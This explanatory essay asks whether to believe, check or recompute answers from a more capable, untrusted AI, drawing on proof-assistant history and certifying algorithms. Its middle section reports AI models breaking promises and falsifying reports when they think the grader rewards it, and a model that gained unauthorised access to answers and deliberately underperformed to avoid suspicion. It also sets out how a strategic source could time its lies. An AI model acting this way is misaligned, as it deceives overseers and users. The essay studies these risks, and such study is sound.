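# Believing, checking or recomputing the answers of a more capable AI that is not trusted

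## The three options and where they come from

People now ask AI systems for things they could not have produced themselves, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a program in a field they do not know. They can treat the answer in one of three ways. They can *believe* it and use it without testing it. They can *check* it by testing it, usually with extra data the AI returns alongside it, without repeating the work that found it. Or they can *recompute* it by doing the work again with people, programs and machines they already rely on.

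The choice matters little when the user knows the system is reliable or could easily do the work without it. It becomes difficult when the AI is more capable than the user and the user has no assurance that it is right or well-meaning. The AI is then an *untrusted system*. Its output may be accidentally or deliberately wrong, so the user cannot rely on an answer just because the AI gave it. The *trusted setting* consists of the people, programs and machines that the user already assumes work correctly. Calling them "trusted" means that the user depends on them. A trusted program may still contain a bug, and the user will suffer if it does.

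Judging an answer often takes much less skill than finding it, so a weaker party can sometimes judge a stronger one. A person who could never factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether the product is right. In the 1990s, researchers who connected two kinds of mathematical software based their method on this difference, and the three options come from their work.

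### Linking HOL to Maple

A computer algebra system like Maple or Mathematica takes a mathematical expression and returns another, such as its integral, factorisation or simplified form. A proof assistant like HOL accepts a statement as a theorem only after deriving it through a small set of basic logical rules. Harrison (1994), in the talk *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, described computer algebra systems as easy to use, efficient and powerful but "deductively unsound", and theorem provers like HOL as logically precise but usually difficult to use and often very slow.

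Simple integrals were enough to show the unsoundness. The integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1 is the area under the graph of |x|, which is 1, but Maple returned 0. Mathematica returned 0 for the integral of 1/√(x²) over the same interval, where the area is infinite. Maple was still making such errors when Kaliszyk and Wiedijk (2007), in *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, had it evaluate one integral by two routes and got roughly 0.41 and 1.97. The cause is partly ordinary programming error and partly structural. As Beeson explained in *Mixing Computations and Proofs* (2016), each line of a calculation holds only under certain assumptions (dividing by *c* requires that *c* is not zero), and the designers of these systems gave them no accurate way to track those assumptions.

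Most mathematicians tolerate this. Beeson observes that they accept a result that looks reasonable and think they can recognise a bad one. The same tolerance would be unsafe in a proof assistant, because in ordinary logic any statement can be proved from a single contradiction.

Still, the algebra systems could do things that the proof assistants could not, and John Harrison and Laurent Théry wanted both. They published a short description of a link between HOL and a computer algebra system in 1993, *Reasoning About the Reals*, and Harrison's talk the following year put the design question plainly. HOL could send questions to Maple, but what should it do with the answers? The talk listed these possibilities:

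- trust the computer algebra system completely;
- trust it partially, and tag the theorem;
- do not trust it at all, and check the answer.

A tag marks a theorem as depending on an unchecked answer from Maple. It lets later readers see which results would no longer be proved if Maple turned out to be wrong. Tagging is a form of believing, because it does not test the answer.

Harrison and Théry took the last course, and the talk contains a worked case. Maple gives the integral of sin³*u* from 0 to *t* as

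−⅓ sin²*t* cos *t* − ⅔ cos *t* + ⅔.

An integral can be hard to find, but differentiating it is routine, and HOL can differentiate this expression by its own rules. The expression is 0 at *t* = 0, as it should be, so if its derivative is sin³*t*, Maple's answer is right, however Maple found it. The derivative came out in a different form, and neither program would simplify it to sin³*t*, so Harrison wrote *x* for sin *t* and *y* for cos *t*. He then had to show that a certain polynomial in *x* and *y* is zero, and Maple factorised it as −⅔ *x*(*y*² + *x*² − 1). HOL could confirm the factorisation by multiplying it out, and the bracket is zero because sin²*t* + cos²*t* = 1. The proof does not depend on Maple being right, because HOL could check both the integral and the factorisation.

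Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, turned this into a general method that systematically separates searching for a solution from checking it. They related it to the complexity class NP, which contains roughly those problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if no quick way to find them is known.

### Believing, skeptical and autarkic

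The lasting names for the three options come from *Autarkic computations in formal proofs* (Barendregt and Barendsen, Nijmegen, 2002), which distinguished three styles of using computation in a proof: believing (some later writers say "accepting"), skeptical, and autarkic, meaning self-sufficient. *Dependently Typed Programming based on Automated Theorem Proving* (Armstrong, Foster and Struth, 2018) summarises the distinction by what an outside tool must give the proof assistant. In the accepting style, the tool need not supply a proof. In the skeptical style, it must supply evidence from which the assistant can rebuild the proof internally. In the autarkic style, the assistant relies on its own solvers or on tools that someone has proved correct. The paper calls the autarkic style the ideal, but notes that someone has to reimplement efficient provers inside the proof system.

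Believing is also a matter of degree. The slides *Efficient proofs* (Barendregt, 2002) describe a class of computations whose results a proof assistant accepts as axioms. The class may be empty, as it was for HOL, or it may include everything a computer algebra system can define, and the slides put PVS and ACL2 at that end.

Beeson found the skeptical style too broad and split it in two, which gives four approaches in all. A *believer* uses unverified software and accepts what it returns. The *witness* approach uses unverified software and then tests the result, as Harrison did by differentiating. A *skeptic*, in Beeson's narrower sense, verifies the computation step by step, so the proof assistant has to do the computation itself even if another program has already done it. The *autarkic* approach is to prove an algorithm correct once and then run it without verifying each result.

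Harrison and Théry's "sceptic's approach" is what Beeson calls "witness", so the plainer words *believe*, *check* and *recompute* are less confusing. Checking means testing an answer with a witness. Recomputing includes both redoing the steps and running a proved algorithm oneself, because both are done in the trusted setting.

| Option | Harrison | Barendregt and Barendsen | Beeson |
|---|---|---|---|
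| Believe | trust completely, or trust partially and tag | believing | believer |
| Check | check the answer | skeptical | witness |
| Recompute | not listed | skeptical (steps redone) or autarkic | skeptic or autarkic |

Recomputing differs from checking because the user repeats the work of finding the answer, not because it takes more steps. Armstrong and colleagues compare a tool that recomputes with one that checks, though both are "skeptical" in the older sense. Sledgehammer, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, recomputes with hints. It calls outside provers and then has a prover inside Isabelle search for the proof again, using the facts that the outside prover needed. Armstrong and colleagues' own system, Mella, checks the detailed proof that an outside prover called Waldmeister returns by verifying each rewriting step, with no search. Likewise, a formal proof written by an AI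 is something to check, even if it runs to millions of lines.

### One answer treated three ways

Suppose an AI reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18.

A user who believes the answer writes down 18 and moves on.

A user who checks it needs a little more from the AI, namely the two numbers 4 and −5. The user then confirms three facts by ordinary arithmetic:

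- 252 = 14 · 18
- 198 = 11 · 18
- 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18

The first two lines show that 18 is a common divisor. The third shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, so it divides their difference, 18, and cannot be larger than 18. This argument does not depend on how the AI found 18, 4 or −5.

The test needs both the equation and the divisibility check. Beeson, who uses the same kind of example, mentions only the equation, which alone would let wrong answers through. For example, 8 · 252 − 10 · 198 = 36, but 36 does not divide 198. Divisibility alone would let through common divisors that are not the greatest, such as 6. No such equation exists for 6, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

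A user who recomputes ignores the 4 and the −5 and runs Euclid's algorithm, dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainder:

- 252 = 1 · 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 · 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 · 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 · 18 + 0

The last remainder before zero is the greatest common divisor, 18. With numbers this small, recomputing takes about as much work as checking, so the example illustrates the options but is little guide to how much work each takes in general. Recomputing also requires the user to know a method for finding greatest common divisors, while checking requires only an understanding of why the test is sufficient, which someone who had never heard of Euclid's algorithm could follow. Proof assistants use the same arrangement in practice. For example, Beeson reports that a file by the mathematician Thomas Hales for HOL Light, a relative of HOL, computes a greatest common divisor outside the logic and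 then checks the answer inside it.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

The numbers 4 and −5 are a *certificate* (also called a "witness"), extra data that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer. That procedure, the *checker*, accepts or rejects the answer according to a *specification*, the exact statement of what counts as a right answer. Here the specification is "the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198".

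A good checker has two properties. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *w* for the certificate.

*Soundness* means that if *y* is a wrong answer to *x*, the checker rejects (*x*, *y*, *w*) for every *w*. Some checkers make random choices and meet a weaker condition, accepting a wrong answer with at most a small stated probability.

*Completeness*: if *y* is the right answer to *x*, then there is at least one *w* for which the checker accepts.

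The greatest-common-divisor checker is both sound and complete. It is sound because the argument about *d* holds for any coefficients. It is complete because suitable coefficients exist for every pair of positive whole numbers, a result known as Bézout's identity.

A failure of soundness means that the user relies on something false, while a failure of completeness means that a right answer has no certificate the checker will accept. Even a complete checker guarantees only that an acceptable certificate exists, not that the untrusted system will supply it. When Armstrong and colleagues gave Waldmeister up to 300 seconds for each problem, it proved 372 statements of group theory, but Mella could rebuild only 159 of the proofs. Many of the rest introduced new constants or variables that Mella's code could not place. Mella rebuilt all 18 of the ring theory proofs. The rejected proofs meant wasted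 work, but there was no false theorem among the results.

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a conclusion to be safe to rely on. For the check above, it consists of the user's arithmetic, the argument that the test suffices, and the specification. For the recomputation, it contains Euclid's algorithm and whatever carries it out. Believing an answer puts the AI itself into the trusted base.

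All three options leave something that must be trusted, and a tool that verifies other tools raises the question of what verifies it. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) answers that the last tool in the chain must be simple enough to end the regress. The working standard comes from the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who held that a proof-checking program should be small enough for a human to verify its code by hand. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, point out that even a proof of several megabytes needs only a small program to confirm that every step follows the rules. Recomputing tends to require trust in more software. Proof assistants often run a proved algorithm by translating it into an ordinary programming language for speed, and the user then also depends on the translator, the compiler and the operating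 system. Beeson calls this a "minor scandal" because it brings an element of belief back into a style that was supposed to be self-sufficient.

### From faulty software to a capable AI

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes computer algebra systems as question-answering systems for a subset of mathematics. An AI that answers questions is the same kind of system with a much wider subject. Its user has the same three options, but chooses among them in different circumstances.

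Maple's errors were not deliberate. It gave everyone the same wrong value for the integral of √(x²), whether or not anything depended on the answer. When a source's errors are not deliberate, a good record on past questions is some evidence that its next answer will be right, and an answer that looks reasonable is at least somewhat more likely to be right. Both inferences weaken when the source may choose its errors. A hostile system could answer correctly wherever it expected a test and wrongly where a mistake would do the most damage, and it could pick wrong answers that look reasonable. It could also search for a flaw in a checker that a buggy program would trigger only once in a million runs.

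Soundness is valuable here because it doesn't depend on where the certificate came from. The definition covers every possible *w*, including certificates that a clever adversary worked on for a long time. If the checker and the specification are correct, no choice of coefficients will make the checker accept 36 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198.

Harrison and Théry used Maple to save effort, and someone with enough patience could have done the same work in HOL. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk made some progress towards this by building a prototype algebra system inside HOL Light that proves a theorem for every simplification it makes. But a person facing an AI more capable than any tool they trust may be unable to build anything comparable, because they don't know a method that would find the answer. They could then recompute the answer only with hints from the AI, if at all.

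Checking is more reliable, but only where the specification allows a test, and a small change in the question can make that test unavailable. In Beeson's example, substituting a number into an equation may show whether the number is a solution, but not whether it is the only one, because the substitution also works when the AI has left out other solutions.

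## Believing: when an untested answer may be used

People use many of an AI's answers without testing them, often for good reasons. No test may be available, as with the missing solutions in Beeson's example, or the test may take more time than the answer is worth. A user who believes an answer in such a case is usually relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The system has been right before.
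2. This question is like the earlier ones.
3. The system has no reason to mislead here.
4. If the answer is wrong, the user can afford the error.

The first three premises depend on one another. A good record helps only if the new question resembles those in the record and the system behaves the same way on both. The premise that the user can tolerate an error is separate, because a user who could tolerate any wrong answer would not need the other premises.

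### What a good record shows

In some fields the record is now very good. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, meaning language models with tools for running code and searching the web, on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. The agents worked without human hints. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right with web access, at a cost of $116 or a little over $2 a problem, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right both times. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, scored between 21 and 27.

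Astra was right on several more problems than Chandra and colleagues first thought. When they went back to the experts who contributed these problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, the solutions all matched Astra's answers. People usually overrule a source because they think their own judgement is better, but on these problems an expert who overruled Astra would mostly have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The comparison slightly favours Astra, though, because Chandra and colleagues rechecked a solution when Astra disagreed with it, so they could have missed an error that Astra and the expert shared.

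How much such a record proves depends on the kind of errors the system makes. If errors are accidental and each answer is wrong with the same probability *p*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1% or more, a run of 300 right answers would have a probability below 5%, so such a run is fair evidence that *p* is under 1%. By the same reasoning, one failure in 50 shows only that Astra's error rate on such problems is probably below about 9%.

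Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, and they could not rule out that some solutions had leaked, since some experts had used AI tools to work them out. They also graded only final answers, so the score is better evidence for Astra's numbers than for its derivations. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that matching numbers alone do not show that an analytical argument is valid.

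### Whether the new question is like the old ones

The integral for which Kaliszyk and Wiedijk got two values from Maple shows how a question can look like earlier ones and differ in the one respect that matters. It was

∫₀^∞ e^(−(x−1)²) / √x dx.

They first used Maple to find a general formula with *t* in place of the 1, then substituted *t* = 1 and got 0.4118623312. When Maple evaluated the original integral numerically, it returned 1.973732150.

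The smaller value is impossible. Between 0 and 1, the factor 1/√x is at least 1, so the integral over that interval is at least the area under e^(−(x−1)²), which is about 0.75. The rest of the range adds more.

The formula contains *t* only as *t*², so it gives the same value for *t* = 1 and *t* = −1, but the integral has different values there. The curve e^(−(x−t)²) is a bell with its peak at *x* = *t*. The peak lies inside the range of integration for *t* = 1 and outside it for *t* = −1, where only the tail contributes. The value 0.41 is correct for *t* = −1. Maple had returned a formula that holds for negative *t* but had left out that condition.

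The requirement that *t* is negative is a *side condition*, one of the assumptions that Beeson found algebra systems unable to track accurately. If the system keeps only the resulting formula, the user gets a formula that is right for some inputs and wrong for others, with no indication of which. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's system avoids this by keeping a list of assumptions. Until the user states an assumption such as *x* > 1, it simplifies √(x·x) only to |x| and does not reduce *x*/*x* to 1. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk also mention errors from confusing the branches of many-valued functions, such as the two square roots of a number.

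Testing Maple's formula on a hundred negative values of *t* would have revealed no errors, but the formula gives a wrong answer at *t* = 1. Language models can also ignore the conditions under which a formula holds. Chandra and colleagues report that, on a physics problem set in four spacetime dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a relevant paper that hold in five dimensions and need changing for four.

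The choice of problems matters for the same reason. Chandra and colleagues wanted a representative set and did not look for problems designed to defeat the agents. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which every other agent failed too. This unusual problem gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues expect that more problems of this kind would lower the scores. Astra's success on the other 49 problems is therefore little reason to trust its answer to a question like this one.

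### Errors that the source can choose

Because Maple's errors did not depend on whether anyone was testing it, a user could test some answers and expect the untested ones, on similar questions, to be about as good. This inference fails when the source can choose when to err. Compare an honest source, which always does its best and is wrong with probability *p*, with a strategic source, which answers correctly whenever it expects a test or the question is unimportant, and answers falsely on one question where a false answer serves some aim of its own. Both now give *n* right answers to ordinary questions. The strategic source was certain to produce this record, while the honest source had a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the source is strategic rather than honest change as follows:

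odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 1 / (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the honest source never errs, the factor is 1 and the record is no evidence of which source the user is dealing with. If the honest source errs 1% of the time, the factor is about 20 after 300 right answers. The perfect record has made the strategic source more likely, because an honest source would probably have made a mistake by then. The record is still useful for ruling out incompetent sources, but the worry was that the source is strategic.

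Deliberate errors also do more damage than accidental ones. Accidental errors fall on trivial and important questions alike, so the average harm per answer is the error rate times the average harm per error. A strategic source puts its errors where they do the most harm, so even an error rate of one in ten thousand is not reassuring. Asking again in different words doesn't help much either. Maple returned two values for one integral, which revealed its error, but a strategic source can keep its answers consistent.

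The user can restore part of the inference by choosing at random, after the answers have arrived, which ones to test. The source then cannot tell which answers are safe to falsify. If the user tests a fraction *q* of the answers and the tests are reliable, a source that gives *k* false answers goes undetected with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Testing one answer in ten will almost certainly expose a source that gives 50 false answers, but it will miss a single false answer nine times in ten. Random testing therefore limits how often a source can mislead, but protects much less against one well-placed lie. It also requires answers that the user can test.

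### Whether models have a reason to mislead

Unlike Maple, language models may have a reason to mislead, because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it expects the grader to reward, a tendency called *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Users therefore cannot tell from a good record which kind of model they have.

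The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

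| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. It also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on.

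These figures are a poor guide to how often a released model misleads its users, because they come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the models had no safety training. They do show that a model can have a reason to give an answer that merely looks right, even if it is not hostile to the user. Believing may be the worst way to use such a model's answers, since a user who believes an answer does not grade it. Højmark and colleagues argue that when no grader is present, nothing makes a reward-seeker behave as its developers intended.

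They also cite a case from Anthropic's published report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case is only an anecdote, but it means that errors chosen with a possible test in mind are no longer just theoretical.

### What people do when the system seems to know more

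The four premises assume that the user weighs them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do when they know that a system is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right on three of the four. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

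The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their final answers were right 73 to 74% of the time. The research raised their confidence in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever participants found support for one of the model's claims, they became more confident in its final answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though ten people are too few to prove much.

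These results partly favour believing. If a source is more accurate than its user and errs only by accident, the user may do better to copy its answers than to guess which are wrong. This is consistent with a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, which found that where the AI outperformed people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

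A strategic source would benefit from this deference. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI argued for an answer that was right only half the time. The more capable the AI, the more often the human or machine judges agreed with it, and the less accurate they became. In the first experiment, the participants who caught GPT-3.5 out often did so by getting it to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues doubt this would work on a competent deceiver. Their models were also far weaker than today's, so a current user has more reason to defer and less chance of noticing a contradiction.

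### Affordable errors and tagged results

If the source may choose its errors, the only premise that can justify belief by itself is that the user could tolerate a wrong answer. The user has to consider the worst answer the source could give, because typical wrong answers don't indicate which one a strategic source would choose. A mathematician who asks for ideas to try in a proof can tolerate even bad ideas, because the proof will expose them and only an afternoon will be lost. In other cases the user cannot tell how much harm the worst answer would do. For example, someone who cannot read a program may have no idea what it could do when it runs. If the errors are accidental, the user can instead weigh the expected harm from an error against the effort of testing the answer.

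An error in an accepted answer can also become more serious later, because people reuse answers. A rough figure that was good enough for a first estimate may end up in a final budget, and a claim that a mathematician assumed while exploring may end up in the proof of a theorem.

Harrison's tags can keep track of this, provided that anything derived from a tagged result inherits its tag. Suppose a proof assistant holds three results:

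- *A*, which it has proved in full and which has no tag
- *B*, an integral taken from Maple, with the tag "Maple"
- *C*, a claim taken from an AI, with the tag "AI"

A theorem *D* derived from *A* and *B* gets the tag "Maple". A theorem *E* derived from *C* and *D* gets both tags. If the integral turns out to be wrong, the user knows that *B* is false and that *D* and *E* have lost their support, while *A* and *C* are unaffected. If someone instead proves the integral correct, *B*, *D* and *E* lose the tag "Maple".

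A tag works like a hypothesis. The tagged *D* amounts to "if Maple's integral is right, then *D*", and the proof assistant has proved this conditional even if the integral is wrong.

Tags do not make errors rarer, and they are easily lost, for example when someone copies a number from *E* into a spreadsheet. They also become less useful as the user believes more answers, because if nearly every result depends on the same AI, the tag no longer distinguishes between them. An accidental mistake in one answer mainly affects what the user derived from it, but a deliberate falsehood casts doubt on everything the source has supplied. A tag should therefore name both the answer and the source.

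### Trusting a system on every question

The most complete form of belief is to assume that a system is never wrong about anything. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a theorem about this assumption. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, for example by replying "don't know", and they define three properties:

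- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, so that it answers every question correctly or abstains.
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

The theorem is that no system can have all three. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system *S* that gives a verdict, for every program, on whether it always finishes running. Suppose a program *G* runs *S* on *G* itself. *G* then goes into an endless loop if the verdict is that *G* always finishes, and stops at once if the verdict is anything else.

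Suppose *S* is safe. It cannot reply that *G* always finishes, because *G* would then loop forever and the reply would be false. So *S* gives some other reply, and *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *S* can follow this argument and conclude that *G* always finishes, but *S* can never give that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that *S* cannot, so *S* is not an AGI. Building a better system that handles *G* does not help, because the same construction produces a new program that system cannot handle.

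A later version by Panigrahy and Sharan, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fit the definitions better. It also extends the result to systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are right to within 0.25, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

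"Trusted" here means only that some people make the assumption, which Panigrahy and Sharan stress may be mistaken. In this respect it resembles a user's trust in a trusted base. But it is all or nothing, and leaves out confidence in a single answer or field, the evidence behind that confidence, the system's possible motives, and the harm an error would do. A physicist who believes Astra's numbers on routine calculations does not trust Astra in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to that decision. The theorem also does not imply that a trusted system will mislead anyone. A safe system abstains when it cannot solve a problem, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that it could still solve a vast number of interesting ones.

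The human's advantage over *S* also depends on belief. The proof that *G* always finishes assumes that *S* is safe, so under the tagging rule its conclusion should carry the tag "*S*". If *S* is not safe, it may reply that *G* always finishes, *G* will then run forever, and the person who trusted *S* will have drawn a false conclusion from a valid argument.

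## Certificates and the tasks that have them

How easily a user can check an answer depends on what certificates the question allows. Some certificates fit on one line, while a proof that an object does not exist may take gigabytes. For many ordinary questions, such as which job to take, nobody knows what a certificate would look like.

### What a certifying algorithm returns

An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and its user usually cannot tell whether *y* is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that complex tasks need programs that return more. A *certifying algorithm* returns a witness *w* along with *y*. Its designer also supplies a *witness predicate* W(*x*, *y*, *w*), a condition that holds only if *y* is a right answer to *x*. This is soundness again, and the checker is a program that evaluates W. McConnell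 and colleagues add two requirements, which they leave informal on purpose:

- *Checkability*: it is trivial to decide whether W(*x*, *y*, *w*) holds.
- *Simplicity*: there is an elementary proof that *y* is right whenever W(*x*, *y*, *w*) holds.

Each requirement excludes a useless kind of certificate. Suppose *w* is a complete record of the program's run, and W holds if the record is accurate. A computer can check the record line by line, but this confirms only that the program produced *y*. The user would still need a proof that the program is correct to conclude that *y* is right, so the certificate fails the simplicity requirement. Similarly, a full record of the arithmetic inside an AI model's neural network would show that the network gave this answer, but nobody has a proof that the network's answers are right. W could instead be the condition "*y* is a right answer to *x*". That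 condition obviously suffices, but deciding whether it holds may require solving the original problem, so it fails the checkability requirement.

The standard example of a good certificate concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. The task is to decide whether every node can be coloured red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, which gives the user nothing to check. When a certifying algorithm answers yes, it also returns the colouring, and the user checks that the ends of each edge have different colours.

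If the reply is "no", the certificate is an *odd cycle*, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. For example, five nodes A, B, C, D and E might be joined in a ring. If A is red, B must be green, C red, D green and E red, but an edge joins E to A, which is also red. Starting with green fails in the same way, and so does any other loop of odd length. A user who sees such a loop knows the answer is no, even if the graph has a million other nodes.

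Conversely, every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The user does not need to know this, but it matters to the designer, who wants an algorithm that always finds one certificate or the other. A slightly modified version of the usual method does this. It colours one node red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, and records which node each colour came from. If an edge ends up with the same colour at both ends, the algorithm traces the colours back from each end until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge form an odd cycle.

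Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, a software library, after discovering that at least two of its major programs had been wrong when first released. One of them tested whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. The test takes 900 lines of code, and its checkers take 130. Another program, which pairs up as many nodes of a graph as possible, takes 280 lines, and its checker takes 26. A user who checks the answer does not have to trust the longer program. But the checker must read the question *x* from the user's own copy, because a faulty or hostile program could alter the question to fit its answer.

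### Answers that prove themselves

The easiest claims to certify are that something exists, because the object itself is the certificate. Harrison (2013), in *Combination and certification of proof tools*, gives the example of proving that 2³² + 1 is not prime. The factors are the certificate:

2³² + 1 = 641 × 6,700,417.

Likewise, if a solver finds values that make a complicated logical formula true, the user can check them by substituting them into the formula. An antiderivative can also be checked directly, so Harrison and Théry could test Maple's by differentiating them. Harrison considers *definite* integrals, such as the area under a curve between two limits, much harder to certify. Their answers are often just numbers, which leaves no function to differentiate.

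In October 2026 an AI found something people had sought for years. Much of the web's security relies on *elliptic curves* that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. These curves have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated with remainders on division by a large prime (Cook 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Someone free to choose *b* could in principle pick a value that weakens the encryption. To rule this out, the standard derived *b* by applying a fixed scrambling function to a 160-bit number called a *seed*. But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and it did put a backdoor into a different standard. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

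The story was wrong. An Anthropic employee put the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude without mentioning the sentence. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator called drand48, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, who had offered a prize for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it by writing the procedure afresh:

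1. Start the generator from the current time, counted in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Generate random bytes, and treat each run of 20 bytes as a candidate seed.
3. Reject the candidate if its curve does not meet the requirements, and go on to the next.

For P-256, one of the two curves that Valsorda singles out as especially widely used, the certificate consists of the starting value 871696354 and the candidate number 1,842. The starting value is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Anyone can run the generator from that value and compare candidate 1,842 with the published seed. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so even ten thousand candidates from each second make about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers, out of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that any of them would equal the P-256 seed by accident is below one in 10³⁶. The same procedure also produces the seeds of the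 other curves.

Cook points out that the search took a lot of brute force. The certificate gives the exact second and position, so the check requires no brute force.

The pair of numbers certifies where the seed came from, but people mainly wanted to know that nobody had planted a weakness, and the evidence for that is less direct. Valsorda found that the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published. The P-256 seed was the second acceptable one from its starting time, and nobody has explained why the NSA passed over the first. Valsorda therefore calculated that if the NSA could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for planting a weakness, from Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, exploited 70 bits. Having only 30 bits rules out that attack and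 others like it, but it doesn't prove that the curves have no other weaknesses.

### Absence, optimality and the classes NP and coNP

Failing to find something shows that it does not exist only if the search covered every possibility. Claims of optimality raise the same difficulty, because each includes a claim that nothing better exists. "The shortest route is 90 km" means that there is a route of 90 km, which a map can confirm, and that there is no shorter one.

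Computer scientists describe this contrast with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in *coNP* if every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is a question in NP, because the assignment is the certificate. Nobody has found a type of short certificate that works for every formula with no satisfying assignment, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

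A more capable AI would not overcome this limit. It may find a certificate that people have missed, but it cannot supply a short one if every certificate for a "no" answer is astronomically long.

| Question | What proves "yes" | What proves "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can two colours colour this graph? | a colouring | an odd cycle |
| Can someone split this number into smaller factors? | the factors | a primality certificate |
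| Can a quantity exceed this limit under linear constraints? | a point where it does | a list of multipliers |
| Can any assignment satisfy this formula? | the assignment | a refutation, perhaps a very long one |

The first three questions have short certificates for both yes and no answers, so they lie in both NP and coNP. McConnell and colleagues prove that the same holds for every yes-or-no question whose answers all have short, quickly checkable certificates. Their definition does not require certificates to be short, however, because long ones have also proved useful.

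### A certificate that a number is prime

A factor shows that a number is not prime. It is less obvious what could show that a number is prime, but in 1975 Vaughan Pratt proved that every prime has a short certificate. Harrison reports that the proof assistant HOL Light uses a related method based on a theorem of Pocklington. For example, the certificate for 641, one of the two factors above, consists of the number 3 and the factorisation 640 = 128 × 5.

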